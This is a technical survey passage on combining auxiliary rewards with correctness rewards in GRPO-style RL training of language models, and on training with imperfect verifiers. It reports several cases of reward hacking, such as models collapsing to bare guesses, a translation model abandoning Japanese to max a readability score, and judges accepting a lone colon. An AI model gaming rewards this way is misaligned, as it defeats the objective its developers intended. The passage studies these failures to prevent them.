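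| Bayesian optimization | A training run for every trial | Scores vary between runs | Detectable |
| Gradient agreement | A separate gradient for each signal | Weak agreement can look like conflict | Dropped if it conflicts at first |
| GIFT | Running the teacher on each response | Each comparison uses one sampled token | Partly protected by full guidance early on |
| Gradient-based weighting | A separate gradient for each reward | Noisy rewards can gain weight | May lose weight too soon |

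Calculating separate gradients takes a lot of compute for large models. Lu and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating them only for the middle layers. GIFT avoids the extra computation by working with next-token scores, where a formula gives both parts of the distillation gradient without another backward pass through the model.

Noise matters most when an auxiliary reward helps only slightly, because a test on a single batch can easily give the wrong result, as can a test on a small trusted set. Averaging over many batches makes the test more reliable, but the model may change in the meantime.

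Gradient-based weighting has a more serious problem with noise, because an objective's influence includes the squared length of its own gradient, which noise increases on average. A reward that varies at random can therefore gain weight even though its expected gradient is zero. Developers could avoid this by estimating each gradient on two separate batches and taking the inner product of the two estimates, so that independent noise averages out.

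Delayed benefits are harder to handle. Suppose a reward for checking answers makes a model's responses longer and, at first, less accurate, because many hit the length limit. A gradient test would drop the reward before the model had learned to check well enough to benefit. Incremental meta-gradient learning can handle some of these cases, because it tracks how earlier weights changed the policy and can credit them when the benefit arrives. This works only if the weight has stayed high enough for the model to learn the skill.

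A simpler option, used by GIFT, is to apply the full auxiliary signal for a fixed period before filtering it, though the right length is hard to predict. On the 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 79.0% with 10 initial steps of full guidance, 78.0% with none and 77.3% with 20. Li, Gao and colleagues compared these lengths on the same benchmarks as their main results, so the advantage of 10 steps may not carry over to other tasks.

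## Combining auxiliary rewards with a primary reward

Many developers add the auxiliary reward to the primary one with a small fixed weight instead of learning the weight. They assume that a reward worth a tenth of a point can't do much damage when a correct answer earns a full point. This assumption can fail under GRPO, because the method divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

### Why a small weight may not contain a reward

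Suppose a model samples eight answers to a hard problem. All eight are wrong, and one is short enough to earn a length reward with weight w. The group's mean reward is w/8 and its population standard deviation is w√7/8, so the short answer's advantage is

(w − w/8) / (w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers and only one is short enough to earn a length bonus of w. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation cancels w, so the short answer gets an advantage of 2.65 whether w is 0.1 or 0.001, and each of the others gets −0.38. Without a length bonus, a single correct answer among seven wrong ones would also get 2.65. The model therefore learns as strongly from a short wrong guess as it would from a correct answer.

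The weight works as intended when the group contains a correct answer. If one answer is correct and long, another is wrong and short, and w is 0.1, their advantages are 2.63 and −0.11. Hard problems cause trouble because a group may contain no correct answer. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will produce no correct answer in 17% of groups of eight. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups.

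One remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does. The short answer's advantage is then 0.0875 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.000875 at a weight of 0.001.

### Constraints

A constraint replaces the fixed weight with a target. A developer might ask for the highest accuracy at which at least half of the responses stay under 200 tokens. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the general form of such problems, which is to maximize the expected return while keeping an expected cost at or below a limit d. The standard method trains on

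return − λ(cost − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. It raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, eventually to zero, once the cost is within the limit.

The multiplier is still a weight, so it cancels in the same way if developers add the terms before GRPO normalizes them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by standardizing each term within the group before applying the multipliers. In the group of eight wrong answers, a multiplier of 0.1 then gives the short answer an advantage of 0.26, and a multiplier of 0.001 gives it 0.003.

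A limit on average response length doesn't control how length varies across problems. A model could meet the limit by reasoning at length on easy problems and guessing on hard ones.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO and MO-GRPO also standardize each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. GDPO then rescales the totals across the training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't produce larger updates.

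*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) addresses rewards on different scales. When rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training. Under MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71.

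They tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Trained with GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all, producing output that the readability formula scored at 0.99. A GPT judge assessing both qualities preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

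Equal influence suits a case like this, where both rewards matter and the damage comes from their difference in scale. It works less well when auxiliary rewards are unreliable, because standardizing gives a randomly varying reward the same influence as correctness and doesn't account for how hard each reward is to earn. The table shows each response's advantage under four rules for the earlier remainder problem, using only the correctness and length rewards. The last column uses a gate that gives a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.5 for any other correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

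| Response | Plain sum | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Separate normalization | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working, answer 4 | 0.58 | 1.72 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| Bare answer 1 | 0.58 | −0.48 | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| Bare answer 16 | 0.58 | −0.48 | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| Fluent working, answer 10 | −1.73 | −0.76 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

Separate normalization gives the correct answer the largest advantage, 0.73, but it still reinforces the two guesses, whose advantages add up to 0.84. The small weight works here because the group contains a correct answer.

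*GDPO* argues for normalizing each reward separately on different grounds. When two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them the same advantages as when the totals are 0 and 2, although the second case involves success on two rewards. GDPO gives the second case twice the advantage. The paper also claims an improvement when three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, a case where GRPO provides no learning signal because all the totals are equal. That claim is wrong for equal weights, because the two sets of standardized scores are opposites and add up to zero. With unequal weights, some of the signal from the more heavily weighted reward remains.

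In the paper's experiments, GDPO beat GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. On AIME competition problems, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 6.3 points while keeping more responses short. But when one reward was much easier to earn than another, even a large weight on the harder reward did not always make the model prioritize it. Granting the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better.

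### A model of two competing rewards

Li and colleagues explain why an easy reward wins. In their simplified model, a policy answering one prompt chooses among three behaviours, and each of two rewards is either 0 or 1:

- Doing nothing useful earns neither reward.
- Guessing always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability η.
- Solving earns both rewards with probability η. The rest of the time, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and otherwise nothing.

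With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing scores 1.10 points on average, and trying to solve the problem scores 1.01. In general, the plain sum gives guessing (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more points than trying to solve the problem.

Their theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives more for one success than for none, and never gives less for two than for one. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO drives the probability of guessing towards 100% from any starting point. For example, suppose a policy starts by solving 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. At first it solves increasingly often, but it then shifts towards guessing, and after 10,235 steps it guesses 99% of the time.

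The theorem assumes that the policy follows the average update exactly, with no sampling noise, clipping or penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also assumes that guessing earns more reward than solving from the start, so it is not very surprising that the policy eventually switches to guessing. The more useful finding is that it switches even when solving has a large head start. In one case, though, Li and colleagues needed a million steps to see the switch, far more than a typical training run.

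The proof doesn't extend to separate normalization. In numerical calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO ended up guessing whenever η was below 0.18. Above that, the outcome depended on the starting point. These results may explain why GDPO did well with a format reward for tool use, where a correct tool call in the required format earns both rewards, so the two seldom compete.

The table gives the largest safe weight on the auxiliary reward under this model, as a fraction of the primary weight, when no response can earn both rewards.

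| Chance that solving succeeds (ρ) | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO, mostly solving at first | GRPO, mostly guessing at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A zero means that even a weight of 0.001 led to guessing. At a success rate of 0.2 or lower, GRPO had no safe weight from either starting point. Training sets usually include some problems this hard, so a weight that is safe for most of the set may still teach the model to guess on the rest. Without the division, some weight is always safe in this model, but it must be smaller than the success rate on the hardest problem.

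### Paying only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' own method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), multiplies the two rewards together in a way that still pays for a correct answer alone:

TAG reward = primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, this is the gate in the table of four responses. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward is zero, so nothing changes. Li and colleagues prove that, in the same simplified model, TAG drives the policy towards solving from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as solving sometimes succeeds.

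In October 2026 they reported testing several rules on two Qwen3 models, which they trained for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward was given for responses under 200 tokens. The other was given for any negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in a grader, although only about 5% of correct answers were negative. The main measure was pass@4, the share of problems a model solves at least once in four attempts. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

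| Training rule | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Mean tokens | Correct and short | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% | 0.040 |
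| Plain sum, no division | 0.212 | 9 | 19.6% | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% | 0.021 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every combination except TAG led the model to write a bare answer of about nine tokens. TAG lowered pass@4 by five points compared with correctness alone and shortened responses by 44%.

The small weight failed on brevity but nearly matched the correctness reward alone on the negative-answer test. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the same weight produced negative answers almost every time and a pass@4 of 0.040. A developer who tuned the weight on one model could therefore get a very different result on another.

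Taking the smaller of the two rewards is also a kind of gate, since wrong answers are never rewarded. But correct long answers get no reward either, so training did not reinforce long reasoning while the model learned to be concise. The model gave fewer correct short answers than with TAG, even though these were the only answers rewarded.

The constraint asked for half of the responses to be short. Once the model passed that target, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and correctness was the only reward left. The model didn't recover, probably because it no longer wrote the longer solutions that correctness could have reinforced. Li and colleagues added the multiplier's term before normalization, so this test doesn't show how the version in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* would perform. They also tested MO-GRPO and the version without division only with equal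 weights, so it's unclear whether either would work with a small weight.

Results on other tasks and models mostly favour TAG. On programming tasks with a reward for fast code, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 was 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with TAG. TAG also cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the sum of the rewards for correctness and negative answers kept up with one trained on correctness alone for most of the run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy, a failure that a short trial would have missed.

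Rewarding brevity lowered accuracy more on Llama models, where the limit was 128 tokens. Accuracy was 76.6% with correctness alone on both the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, but 65.7% and 62.7%, respectively, with TAG. A gate prevents wrong answers from being rewarded, but a model that learns to be brief on correct answers can still become brief on wrong ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, short wrong answers rose from about 7% of responses with correctness alone to 39% with TAG, although TAG never rewarded them.

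Choosing λ matters much less than choosing a weight in a sum. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.25 to 4 on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone and 11.9% for the plain sum.

### Finding the primary reward by probing

Developers normally know which reward is primary. TAG can also pick one automatically, by testing each reward alone:

1. Train a copy of the starting model on one reward for 300 steps.
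2. Sample responses from that copy.
3. For each token, calculate the log of its probability under the copy divided by its probability under the starting model, and average over all tokens.
4. Repeat for every reward, choose the one with the smallest average as the primary reward, and discard the copies.

The average is a per-token version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The idea is that a reward with an easy shortcut pushes the model into behaviour it almost never showed before, such as answering a hard problem with a single number. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 1.01 for correctness and 4.18 for brevity. Correctness had the smaller value in every other test too.

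The responses have to come from the trained copy, because the starting model's responses will rarely contain the new behaviour and the measurement will miss it. When the starting model wrote the responses in a test on Qwen3-4B, brevity scored 0.15 and correctness 0.68, so the method would have chosen brevity.

Averaging over tokens also affects the choice. Li and colleagues average per token to make responses of different lengths comparable, which is reasonable, but using the total change per response can reverse the ranking. If the brevity copy writes nine tokens and the correctness copy writes 300, the total is about 38 for brevity and 303 for correctness.

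The probe can fail when the starting model already earns an auxiliary reward most of the time. Training on a reward for polite openings would barely change a model that is already polite, so the probe might select politeness over correctness. Using the probe as a warning about auxiliary rewards is safer than using it to overrule a developer who knows what the model is for. The probe also can't show whether the primary reward itself deserves priority.

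### When every response is correct

A gate has no effect when every response in a group is correct. The responses all get the same primary reward, so the auxiliary reward alone determines their ranking. Suppose TAG gives seven short answers 1 point each and gives an eighth, slightly too long, 0.5 points. The long answer's advantage is −2.65. Reducing λ to 0.01 narrows the reward gap to 0.01 points, but the advantage is still −2.65.

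Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, compare this with a group in which four answers are correct and four are wrong. If both rewards are 1 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones, separate normalization gives each wrong answer −2.00. A correct answer that is slightly too long can thus receive a larger penalty than a wrong one. (Leng and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes the two figures −2.47 and −1.87.)

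To measure the damage, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GDPO on a mixture of mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing. Every task had a length reward, and writing also had a reward-model score. Their gate applied an auxiliary score in full when the primary score was at least 0.5, and otherwise capped it at the primary score. Dropping these auxiliary rewards altogether raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3, so neither keeping nor dropping them worked for both tasks.

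The rewards interfered differently in mathematics and writing. By the end of training, every response was correct in 16% of the mathematics groups used for updates. In writing, where a judge model gives a graded mark as the primary score, the auxiliary rewards increasingly favoured responses with lower marks.

### CONCUR's projection on a small group

CONCUR adjusts the standardized auxiliary scores only as much as needed to ensure that a response with a higher primary score never gets a lower auxiliary score, and that all responses with the maximum primary score get the same auxiliary score.

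Suppose a model writes four programs, and the length reward falls as a program's response gets longer.

| Tests passed | Length reward | Standardized | After averaging at the maximum | After correcting the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.2 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first adjustment replaces the scores of the two perfect programs with their average. The second works up from the lowest primary score. The 50% program has a higher auxiliary score than the 80% program, so CONCUR replaces both auxiliary scores with their average, −0.30. The next score is higher, so no more changes are needed.

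CONCUR then adds the primary reward's standardized scores (−1.59, −0.12, 0.86 and 0.86), giving totals of −1.89, −0.42, 1.16 and 1.16. Under GDPO, the totals before scaling across the batch would have been −1.29, −1.03, 2.36 and −0.05. GDPO would thus have slightly discouraged the longer perfect program, while CONCUR encourages both perfect programs equally.

When the primary reward is simply right or wrong, the projection turns the length scores in a group with both correct and incorrect answers into the correctness scores multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. These adjusted scores make the update larger but don't distinguish between two correct answers. In a group where every answer is correct, they become zero. For mathematics, CONCUR is therefore close to dropping the length reward.

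An adaptive version, CONCUR-A, restores the auxiliary ranking among perfect responses if the auxiliary reward has agreed with the primary one more often than not on passing responses whose primary scores differ. This test can't run on a right-or-wrong reward, so CONCUR-A treats mathematics the same way the default version, CONCUR-T, does.

The table gives average benchmark scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. PAPO is another published method, which standardizes auxiliary scores among passing responses only.

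| Method | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 41.3 | 62.3 |
| GDPO without the auxiliary rewards | 49.2 | 57.0 |
| PAPO | 39.1 | 59.0 |
| CONCUR-T | 48.8 | 68.6 |
| CONCUR-A | 49.5 | 66.8 |

On this model and two others, both versions of CONCUR averaged more than four points above GDPO across 15 benchmarks. In further tests that separated the two conditions, preserving the primary order raised the writing score by at least 4.5 points on every model, and treating perfect responses equally added at least 6.6 points in mathematics.

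The writing results call for some caution because the judge that scored them also supplied the primary reward during training. Under a second judge, CONCUR still beat GDPO on all three models, but on OLMo-3-7B it scored below five of the seven competing methods.

### Keeping or removing the ranking among correct answers

The mathematics benchmarks scored only correctness, so shorter solutions earned no credit. During training, the average length reward on correct mathematics answers fell under CONCUR. A developer who wants short solutions would consider that a loss, and might accept a few points less accuracy in exchange for the 44% reduction in length that TAG achieved on Qwen3-4B.

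Ranking correct answers can also help when length isn't the concern. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without answer keys. They rewarded answers that matched the most common answer in the group, and ranked the matching responses with a bonus or penalty of at most 0.05. One version favoured responses in which the model's uncertainty varied over the whole text but changed smoothly from one part to the next. This version raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.08 points compared with training on the most common answer alone.

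An offline test supports the idea more directly because it used only correct responses. Accuracy was 1.93 points higher (95% interval 0.44 to 3.44) when responses favoured by the same measure received more weight than when all responses were weighted equally. Yet a judge model rated the responses the measure selected slightly lower in quality than randomly chosen correct ones. Ranking responses by their usefulness for training may therefore differ from ranking them by how good they look.

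Gwak and Ritter note that their cap offers little protection when all the responses agree, because the bonus's weight roughly cancels under GRPO. Even a bonus of 0.05 can give one response an advantage of 2.65. A meaningless bonus would have the same effect, so their method needs an informative auxiliary score.

Developers could instead keep the ranking but limit its effect by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The lone bonus would then be worth about 0.05. Experiments by Leng and colleagues suggest this may not be enough when brevity itself reduces accuracy. Removing GRPO's division left mathematics accuracy more than six points below training without the auxiliary rewards, and halving the auxiliary weights in GDPO recovered much less accuracy than dropping them.

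Removing the ranking is the better default when the auxiliary reward is unreliable or the developer added it only to help accuracy. If users value brevity or style, that is a reason to keep the ranking, but the developer should then measure that quality alongside accuracy. CONCUR-A's agreement test is a weak guide for this decision. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the length reward for coding barely passed the test, and CONCUR-A scored 2.4 points below CONCUR-T on coding.

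### A practitioner's correctness gate

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes similar problems in runs on one or a few GPUs. One project trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with five reward components. Training on their weighted sum led to reward hacking, and Verma replaced the sum with a gate based on correctness. GDPO's separate normalization also failed in the book's experiments.

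The auxiliary rewards were still useful. Training on answer accuracy alone collapsed, while training on the combined reward did not, and without rewards for good search behaviour the agent made excessive tool calls. Verma recommends starting with supervised training, then adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and gating on correctness if the model begins to exploit a combined reward. This order makes sense because a gate doesn't help until the model has its first successes. When the reward rises while evaluation results fall, the book advises inspecting each reward component and auditing the agent's behaviour.

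This is one practitioner's experience, and it controls for alternative explanations less well than the experiments on TAG and CONCUR. But it adds a case in which the primary score is graded. Search answers are often scored with F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words of an answer match the reference. A hard threshold at 0.5 would treat scores of 0.49 and 0.51 very differently, whereas a smooth gate can increase the auxiliary reward gradually as F1 rises.

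Verma's gate is named after SiLU, also known as Swish, a smooth function equal to x·σ(x). The gate's value at zero matters because GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, which can turn a tiny difference into a large advantage. Suppose a developer instead multiplied the auxiliary reward by σ(10(F1 − 0.5)), which is also smooth but equals 0.007 when F1 is zero. If only one of eight completely wrong answers earned the auxiliary reward, it would receive 0.007 points and an advantage of 2.65. A gate shaped like x·σ(x) avoids this because it equals exactly zero when the score is zero.

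## Training with verifiers that make mistakes

A gate protects the main objective only when the verifier is right. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, that answer receives the primary reward and every auxiliary reward behind the gate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct but had been rejected, most often because they used an unexpected language, format or notation. Language models used as judges more often accept wrong answers, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

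Training can still work when a verifier makes many mistakes. The outcome depends on J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) and on whether the model can learn to cause the mistakes.

### The threshold at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO changes a model's accuracy on one prompt when the verifier errs at random. Let c be the model's chance of answering correctly. The verifier accepts a share q = FPR + Jc of all responses, so the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). Correct answers earn J more than wrong ones on average. GRPO divides by σ, so their average advantages differ by J/σ. In the simplest version of the model, accuracy then changes at the rate

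η × (J/σ) × c²(1 − c)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive. Accuracy therefore rises towards 100% when J is above zero, stays put when J is zero and falls towards zero when J is negative.

The result assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, that each update is small, and that the group is large enough for averages to stand in for individual samples. The basic version has no penalty for drifting from a reference model. The model must also solve the prompt occasionally, because GRPO can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

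Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. At J = 0.5, they estimate that training takes about twice as long. The delay can be much greater late in training. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 25% each, the formula gives half the error-free speed when the model is 50% accurate, but only about a ninth when it is 99% accurate. At 99%, a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary, while the faulty one still rejects a quarter of the correct answers, which keeps σ large.

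To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as correct and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, with no drift penalty, for 1,410 steps per run, or two passes through the data. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
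|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts, although only one setting has a negative J. Rad and colleagues note that responses cut off at the length limit scored zero, which may have lowered the effective J. The experiment ended while the noisy runs were still behind, so it doesn't show that they would eventually catch up.

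At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts better results from the verifier with no false negatives. The general formula explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives, though the ratio shrinks to about 1.25 for the groups of eight used in the experiment. Above 50% accuracy the order reverses, so false negatives should do more harm once a model solves most problems.

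### What changes the endpoint

Many training runs do penalize drift, and the penalty can turn a delay into a permanent loss. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analysed an idealized version of GRPO in which accuracy settles where

log-odds of c = log-odds of the reference model's accuracy + J / (βσ)

and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and β = 1. With a perfect verifier, accuracy settles at 68%. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 25% each, it settles at 41%, however long training continues. If β is 0.1, both figures exceed 99.9%, so this loss matters mainly under a strong penalty.

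A model's earlier training can also let its accuracy rise when the verifier doesn't meet the threshold. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability, may have amplified the model's useful habit of reasoning in code. The model may instead have seen the test problems before. A rising benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that the verifier is informative.

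### The backward correction

If developers know both error rates, they can rescale the verdicts so that the errors cancel on average. A verifier that pays 1 for acceptance gives a wrong answer an average reward of FPR. It gives a correct answer an average of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and this equals FPR + J. Subtracting FPR leaves averages of 0 and J, and dividing by J turns these into 0 and 1. The corrected reward is therefore

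(verdict − FPR) / J

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction. With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.6. An acceptance counts (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejection counts −0.1/0.6 = −0.167. The averages come out as intended:

- correct answers: 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1
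- wrong answers: 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0

The debiased DPO loss applies the same idea to preference labels and has the same weakness. The gap between an acceptance and a rejection is 1/J. As J falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the gap grows from 1.67 to 10, and each mistaken verdict moves the model much further. Overestimating the error rates makes this worse because it lowers the estimate of J. When Cai and colleagues deliberately gave the method wrong estimates, underestimates did little harm but overestimates lowered accuracy.

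### The forward correction and appeals

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the gradient of each accepted response by FNR and that of each rejected response by FNR − 1. In the same example, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7. Correct answers get an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong answers get 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which raises the probability of correct ones.

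The forward weight is the verdict minus a constant, 1 − FNR. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average update in basic policy-gradient training, so the raw verdicts would push the model in the same direction on average. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters in practice because it changes individual updates and interacts with clipping and the drift penalty. When they tested wrong estimates of the error rates, the forward correction was much less sensitive to them than the backward one.

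To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they use appeals:

1. Check every response with a fast rule-based program.
2. Send a random fraction of the rejected responses to a small language model, TinyV, for a second opinion.
3. Divide the number of successful appeals by the fraction sent, which estimates how many correct answers the program rejected.
4. Divide that estimate by the total number of correct answers, counting everything the program accepted as correct.
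5. Smooth the result over recent steps, because the error rate changes as the model does.

Suppose the program accepts 300 of 1,000 responses and rejects 700. Developers appeal 70 of the rejections, and 12 appeals succeed. Scaling this up to all 700 rejections, they estimate 120 false negatives, so the false negative rate is 120/(300 + 120), or about 29%.

This estimate depends on the second judge's accuracy. If 580 of the 700 rejected answers are wrong and the judge accepts 5% of those, it counts about 29 wrong answers as correct, and the false-negative rate appears to be 33%. The calculation also assumes that the rule-based program accepts no wrong answers, which is more plausible for short mathematical answers than for code checked by unit tests.

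### Why GRPO cancels a uniform correction

Replacing each verdict with its backward-corrected value and then running GRPO as usual doesn't change the advantages. Suppose the verifier accepts one of four responses. With the original verdicts, GRPO gives the accepted response an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The corrected rewards are 1.5 for the accepted response and −0.167 for the others, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.72, so the accepted response's advantage is still (1.5 − 0.25)/0.72 = 1.73.

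Subtracting the group mean removes the shift by FPR, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. Together, these steps cancel any correction that multiplies every reward by the same positive number and adds a constant. To avoid this, both papers replace the usual division.

Cai and colleagues use the corrected values directly in the update, dividing only by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the backward correction, they first subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group. This still cancels FPR and leaves the ordinary difference between verdicts, multiplied by 1/J. If J is the same for every prompt, the method just scales up the reward signal.

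Their forward correction changes training more because by default it doesn't subtract a group average. If the verifier rejects all eight responses to a hard problem, GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction gives each response a weight of −0.7, so the model learns to avoid all eight. This may lead it to try other approaches, though the verdicts don't indicate which of the eight was best.

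El Mansouri and colleagues use two versions. The first follows Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group mean. They estimate one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, so this version also only multiplies each centred verdict by 1/J. At J = 0.6, that has the same effect as raising the learning rate by two thirds and cutting the drift penalty by 40%.

Their second version keeps the division but bases it on Z, an estimate of the true rewards' variance that subtracts the variance added by verifier errors. Z changes from group to group, so the correction no longer cancels. The algorithm as printed divides by Z itself, but it should divide by the square root, because Z estimates a variance and GRPO divides by a standard deviation. Z can also be negative in a small group. With 10% false positives, 30% false negatives and six acceptances among eight responses, Z is −0.016. An implementation therefore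 needs a positive lower limit on Z, because a negative value could reverse the update.

### What the corrections achieved

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the Dr. GRPO version with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and programming problems from APPS. They used existing reward models to judge the answers and counted any positive score as acceptance. They estimated each reward model's error rates using a set of correct answers, half of which they had deliberately corrupted. The table gives percentage accuracy.

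| Task and reward model | J | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Llama | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Qwen | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Llama | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Qwen | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | Qwen | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | Llama | 8.6 | 8.7 |

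The largest gains were 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. These gains may not have come from removing errors, because the correction only made the reward signal stronger. In an experiment with artificial errors (10% false positives and 20% false negatives), the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, while the same model trained on perfect verdicts reached 65.7%. Removing errors is unlikely to explain this difference, since it can't make a verifier better than perfect. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer, but the perfect-verdict run may have had too weak a reward signal. An uncorrected run with the reward multiplied by the same factor would settle the question.

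The evidence for the version that divides by Z is cleaner, though it comes from only one artificial setting. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, Qwen's accuracy was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with the correction that GRPO cancels and 77.9% with the division by Z, compared with 78.4% when the verdicts were perfect. The first two methods are identical in theory, so the 0.3-point gap between them roughly indicates how much results vary between runs.

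Cai and colleagues tested appeals with real verifier errors on six mathematics benchmarks. The appeals-only method rewarded each successful appeal, while the last method used appeals only to estimate the false-negative rate for the forward correction. The table gives average accuracy.

| Policy | Untrained | Rule-based rewards | Language-model judge | Appeals only | Appeals with forward correction |
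|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
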